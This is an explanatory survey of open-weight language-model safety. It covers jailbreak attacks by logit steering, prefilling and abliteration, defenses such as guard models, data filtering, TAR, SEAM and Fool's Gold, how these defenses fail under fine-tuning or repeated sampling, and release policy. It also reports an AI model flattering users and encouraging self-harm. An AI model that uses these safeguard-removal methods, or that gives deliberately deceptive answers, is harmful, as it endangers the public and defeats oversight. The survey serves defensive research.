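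They then limited the correction to unsafe passages. The software withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user while a second model, the guard, checks them. If the guard finds something unsafe, the software deletes those tokens and has the original model write a short criticism of what it just said, then continue from there. Harmful answers fell to 4.5%, with a quality score of 56.0. The user waits a little for the first words and never sees the deleted text.

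All three defenses are programs that run beside the model and are not part of its weights. Someone who downloads the model and replaces the decoding software to steer it has no reason to run them. They therefore protect only models that a company runs on its own servers, where outsiders usually can't steer the decoding anyway. They are useful against jailbreaks that work through the prompt, which is what their developers tested.

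Prefilling is a partial exception. Some companies have let customers write the first words of the model's answer, which gives an outsider control over a small part of the decoding. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) tests its own decoding defense against this attack. The attack succeeded against one model without the defense about two thirds of the time, whether the opening was 10, 20 or 40 tokens long. A guard that reads the text as it appears could stop such an answer, because the company still controls everything after the opening.

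### Which attacks the defenders test

Gradient ascent seems to be the only one of these defenses that its developers tested against weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Circuit breakers held up against the attack in an independent test by Wang, Hu and Wagner, but the attack also did poorly against the unprotected models, so the result is weak evidence for the defense.

Newer defenses tend to target threats other than manipulated decoding. *TERM* (2026) uses seven families of jailbreak, all prompt-based. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) trains models to withstand attacks on the particular neurons or internal representations that carry safety behavior, and reports better resistance to a wide range of other jailbreaks it did not train on. A defense that spreads safety more widely through a model might also make it harder to steer during decoding, but this would need a direct test, since steering acts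 on the model's output and leaves its neurons unchanged.

Success against one kind of attack has often failed to predict success against others. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier comparisons of up to 19 attacks and 9 defenses, none of which found a defense that was best overall. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined models protected against harmful fine-tuning. Simpler, well-known attacks that required no fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

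## Limiting the harm from open weights after safeguards are removed

Developers can't count on an open-weight model to keep refusing harmful requests once other people have the weights. The harm then depends on what the model can do when it complies. Developers can still influence that harm before release, through what the model learns and what they publish alongside it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

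In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from training data before pretraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the full data for one and filtered data for the others.

A program first checked every document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless, which cut the share removed from that data from 9.4% to 5.0%. This review took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

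The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

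The filtered models also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, the defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but had no effect on the filtered models.

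O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to do that could run it for longer. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether the need for data would be a meaningful obstacle.

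How much filtering reduces a model's abilities is also uncertain. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and none of their models is competitive with others of its size. A filter that discards 8% of all pretraining documents could do more damage to a model meant to help with advanced medicine. Filtering may also work less well on other models. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and note that developers publish too little about their filters to explain the difference.

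Filtering pretraining data seems to limit what a model knows but not the attitudes it can express. When other groups removed toxic text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove, whereas a model can write something hateful without knowing any precise facts. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent the hostile rants that emulated disalignment produced in response to harmless questions.

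### What a logit shift can't add

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking multiplies the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the unsafe helper's probabilities to the safe helper's, raised to the power α. If a harmful answer depends on a fact with four plausible options, and developers filtered that fact out of the training data for all three models, each model gives each option 25%. The ratio is then 1, so steering leaves the probabilities at 25% for any α. If the answer depends on five such facts, the chance of getting them all right is about one in a thousand. Steering can make the model answer, but the answer will almost certainly be wrong. Emulated disalignment has the same limit, because combining a base model and an aligned version that both give every option 25% produces 25% again.

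The unsafe helper might have learned the fact from the harmful examples in its own training. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 85% and the others 5% each. With α = 1, the steered model also gives the right option 85%, so the large model has contributed nothing and the attacker could have used the helper alone. Raising α to 2 increases the probability to 99%, but this only amplifies the helper's preference, and it would do the same if the helper preferred a wrong option.

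Safeguards added after pretraining leave a difference between the model with safeguards and the one without, which an attacker who has both can compute and reverse. Filtering the pretraining data leaves no such difference unless the developer also publishes an unfiltered version. This argument rests on the formula for the attack. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models through the prompt, the hidden states and the weights, but did not try shifting the predictions.

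An attacker can also supply missing knowledge through the prompt, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering had not reduced their ability to read. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

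O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could read the same text without a model, so the model would add little. This is less reassuring if the person can't tell which sources matter or how to combine them. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think models with expertise may also search better than models without it, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

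### Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

Most developers of open-weight models have already pretrained them on unfiltered data, so researchers have also looked for protections to add after pretraining. One defense, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that it would still prefer refusals after the attack. Another, SEAM, changes the model so that training it to give harmful answers also damages its general abilities.

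Researchers who propose such defenses often report that the defenses resist thousands of steps of harmful training. Casper and colleagues found that the best withstand only several hundred steps when other groups test them.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models in *TAMPERBENCH*, including five protected versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The protections did little against the nine attacks. The most effective protection, TAR, lowered the worst harm rating from 0.88 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. But before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to follow the required answer format.

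The researchers then applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models. On the two models that already followed instructions, four of the defenses left the average harm rating after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected level. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacked models still had average harm ratings of at least 0.70.

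The defenses worked better against a deliberately weakened attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against this weaker attack, the harm rating for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor TAR brought any model's harm rating below 0.82. These defenses might therefore stop a careless attacker, or protect someone who fine-tunes a model on data that happens to contain a few harmful examples.

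Larger models weren't more resistant either. In a smaller set of experiments, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 after harmful fine-tuning and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93, both slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One supplies a compliant opening for the answer. The other is abliteration, which removes the internal signal associated with refusal. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on two sets of harmful requests:

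| Safeguard | AdvBench: no attack | AdvBench: opening supplied | AdvBench: abliteration | BeaverTails: no attack | BeaverTails: opening supplied | BeaverTails: abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 5% | 10% | 97% | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The abliteration figures are high partly because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rate for SEAM was still 84% on AdvBench but only 8% on a third set, HarmBench. With ten variants, the HarmBench rate was 93%.

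The results for TAR are less reliable. The abstract gives success rates below 10% before the attacks, but the TAR model already answered 29% of HarmBench requests. The paper also gives two figures for abliteration of that model on HarmBench, 33% and 77%. TAR's protection also lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 68% to 47%.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense that simulates abliteration during training. Combined with TAR, it reduced the success rate on BeaverTails from 99% to 67% for abliteration and from 77% to 43% for fine-tuning. They conclude that defenses of this kind will remain vulnerable as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

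Neither study tested a logit shift. The closest attack in *TAMPERBENCH* targets internal representations, and it was among the milder ones on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The only attack in the study by Kuo and colleagues that acts solely during decoding is the supplied opening, which had little effect on the larger models. These results don't show that steering would fail, because steering can act on every token and an attacker can increase its strength.

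TAR and SEAM are designed to interfere with training, but steering a large model doesn't involve training it. They could still make weak-to-strong jailbreaking harder if the developer also used them to protect the small models that an attacker could turn into an unsafe helper. The developer would have to protect every small model with the same vocabulary, including earlier releases that can no longer be changed.

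### Corrupting the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes attackers will remove a model's refusals. He trains a model to behave normally as released but give confident, wrong answers to dangerous requests after abliteration. A typical wrong answer looks complete but has one critical element changed, such as a quantity or the order of steps. Strategic Deflection also makes the model appear to comply, but its answer is about a harmless topic.

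To make the behavior depend on the attack, he trains the model to give wrong answers while software simulates abliteration. He separately trains the unaltered model to keep refusing and to stay close to the original on ordinary requests. He first tried this with a harmless marker phrase. A model trained this way produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before the attack and 99.98% after it, while a model given ordinary training produced it in 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

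In the main experiments, he defended eight models, attacked each one and had GPT-4.1 check the answers for flaws that would make a procedure fail. For the seven models that met the standards he had set in advance, 51 to 90% of answers to dangerous requests had such flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than when the same models were attacked without the defense. For the eighth, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, the figure was only 20%.

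A flawed answer is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can ask again. Russinovich therefore asked 64 times and combined the answers by majority vote. The last column gives the share of 24 test requests for which this produced a fully usable procedure:

| Model | Fatally flawed, attacked without defense | Fatally flawed, attacked with defense | Usable after 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 19% | 90% | 8% |
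| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 13% | 51% | 63% |

Voting works when the right value keeps recurring and the wrong ones vary, but fails when the model repeats the same mistake. The defense on the 27-billion-parameter model therefore makes a single answer unreliable, but offers little protection against an attacker who samples many answers and takes the most common one.

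The flaw rates depend on an automatic judge, GPT-4.1. An expert who didn't know its verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws it found, but also found flaws in many answers it had passed. The expert's stricter standard raises the flaw rate for undefended models too, and adjusting for it cuts the estimated benefit of the defense roughly in half.

Russinovich also raises several objections to his own method. A wrong procedure may be more dangerous than the correct one. He judged that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. People often download altered copies of open models for innocent reasons, and they could receive confident falsehoods without knowing why. Someone could use the technique to hide misleading behavior in a model. He has not released any defended model, and says that safe deployment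 would need stronger checks on the false answers.

Attackers with another source of information can undo much of the defense. Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked 14-billion-weight Qwen model on dangerous answers from a different model whose refusals had already been removed. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%, although nobody had checked that the training answers were correct. When he used deliberately false answers instead, the defense remained intact.

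The defense also does nothing against prompt jailbreaks. When prompts got past the refusals of the defended Qwen model, 18.6% of its answers were fatally flawed, about the same as the original model's 20.0%. The false answers appear only when an attack has changed the weights. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking changes neither the weights nor the hidden states that the large model computes from a given text, so it would probably get the same answers as a prompt jailbreak, though nobody appears to have tested this.

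### Choosing what to publish

Fool's Gold works only if the undefended original is secret, because an attacker who can download the original doesn't need the defended version. It is therefore useful only for new models. Keeping the base model secret would also prevent emulated disalignment and the subtraction of an alignment vector, since both need it. But researchers also need base models. They compared published ones with their aligned versions to show how little safety training changes a model's output after the first few tokens.

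Withholding the base model doesn't affect weak-to-strong jailbreaking when the attacker uses small aligned models. A developer could also withhold the small models, but those are the ones people with ordinary computers can run. Anyone with the large model's weights could also try to prune it into a small one, as researchers have done with Llama 2. Giving each model size its own vocabulary would inconvenience users less, though attackers might get around it by converting predictions from tokens to bytes. None of these measures prevents someone from fine-tuning the large model directly.

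Restricting log probabilities protects only models on a company's own servers. Casper and colleagues suggest intermediate stages between a closed service and a full release. The simplest is to give a limited group of people early access. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server and users run the rest, so nobody outside can fine-tune the complete set of weights or subtract from it. Whether steering is still possible depends on which layers the developer keeps, because a user who runs the last layer sees every logit.

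With split deployment, the user's computer and the server must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and it isn't known how easily users could reconstruct the layers kept on the server. Another option is to release the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights.

These stages are meant to find problems while the developer can still respond. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with the larger GPT-OSS model, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month.

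Developers can also remove a model's safeguards before release and measure what the result can do. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risk of an open-weight model. In their 2025 survey, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, GPT-OSS, for which anyone had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. They also want tests to cover other changes that can weaken safety, including merging, pruning and compression. They don't list logit shifts, but the same reasoning applies to them. Tests should also check whether the altered model is still capable. In *TAMPERBENCH*, one small Qwen model became highly compliant after unrestricted fine-tuning, but its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

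### Whether to publish at all

Zhou and colleagues, who developed emulated disalignment, concluded that the AI community should reconsider open access to language models even after safety training. Tests of defenses support this view more strongly than the emulated disalignment experiments did. If every model in *TAMPERBENCH* lost its refusals while keeping most of its ability, then safety training is a poor guide to how a published model will behave once other people can modify it. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protection can at most make removing them burdensome.

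They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The text models are evidence of demand, but they don't show how much harm has followed.

The arguments for openness are that it helps research, widens access and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Casper and colleagues describe the risks at length but also make this case, noting that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models for the same reason. The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies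 in the long run, but say that few studies measure the effect of open-weight AI itself.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers would release a model openly only if credible evidence showed that its risks could be managed. If the evidence had to show that refusals survive tampering, no model in *TAMPERBENCH* would qualify, including small ones that could do little harm. Many models would probably qualify if developers instead had to show that a model isn't dangerous even without refusals, though the most capable ones might not.

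The second standard seems more sensible, because it doesn't depend on a safeguard that nobody can yet make reliable. It would also give developers a reason to filter pretraining data, since a model could pass by lacking dangerous knowledge but not by merely refusing to share it. The evidence for filtering still comes from small models that perform worse than others of their size, and the method doesn't help with skills that have both good and bad uses, such as finding security flaws in software.

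Any such standard would also need wide adoption. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release, because the industry had no common rules. A cautious developer can therefore delay access to a dangerous capability only until a less cautious one publishes a comparable model.
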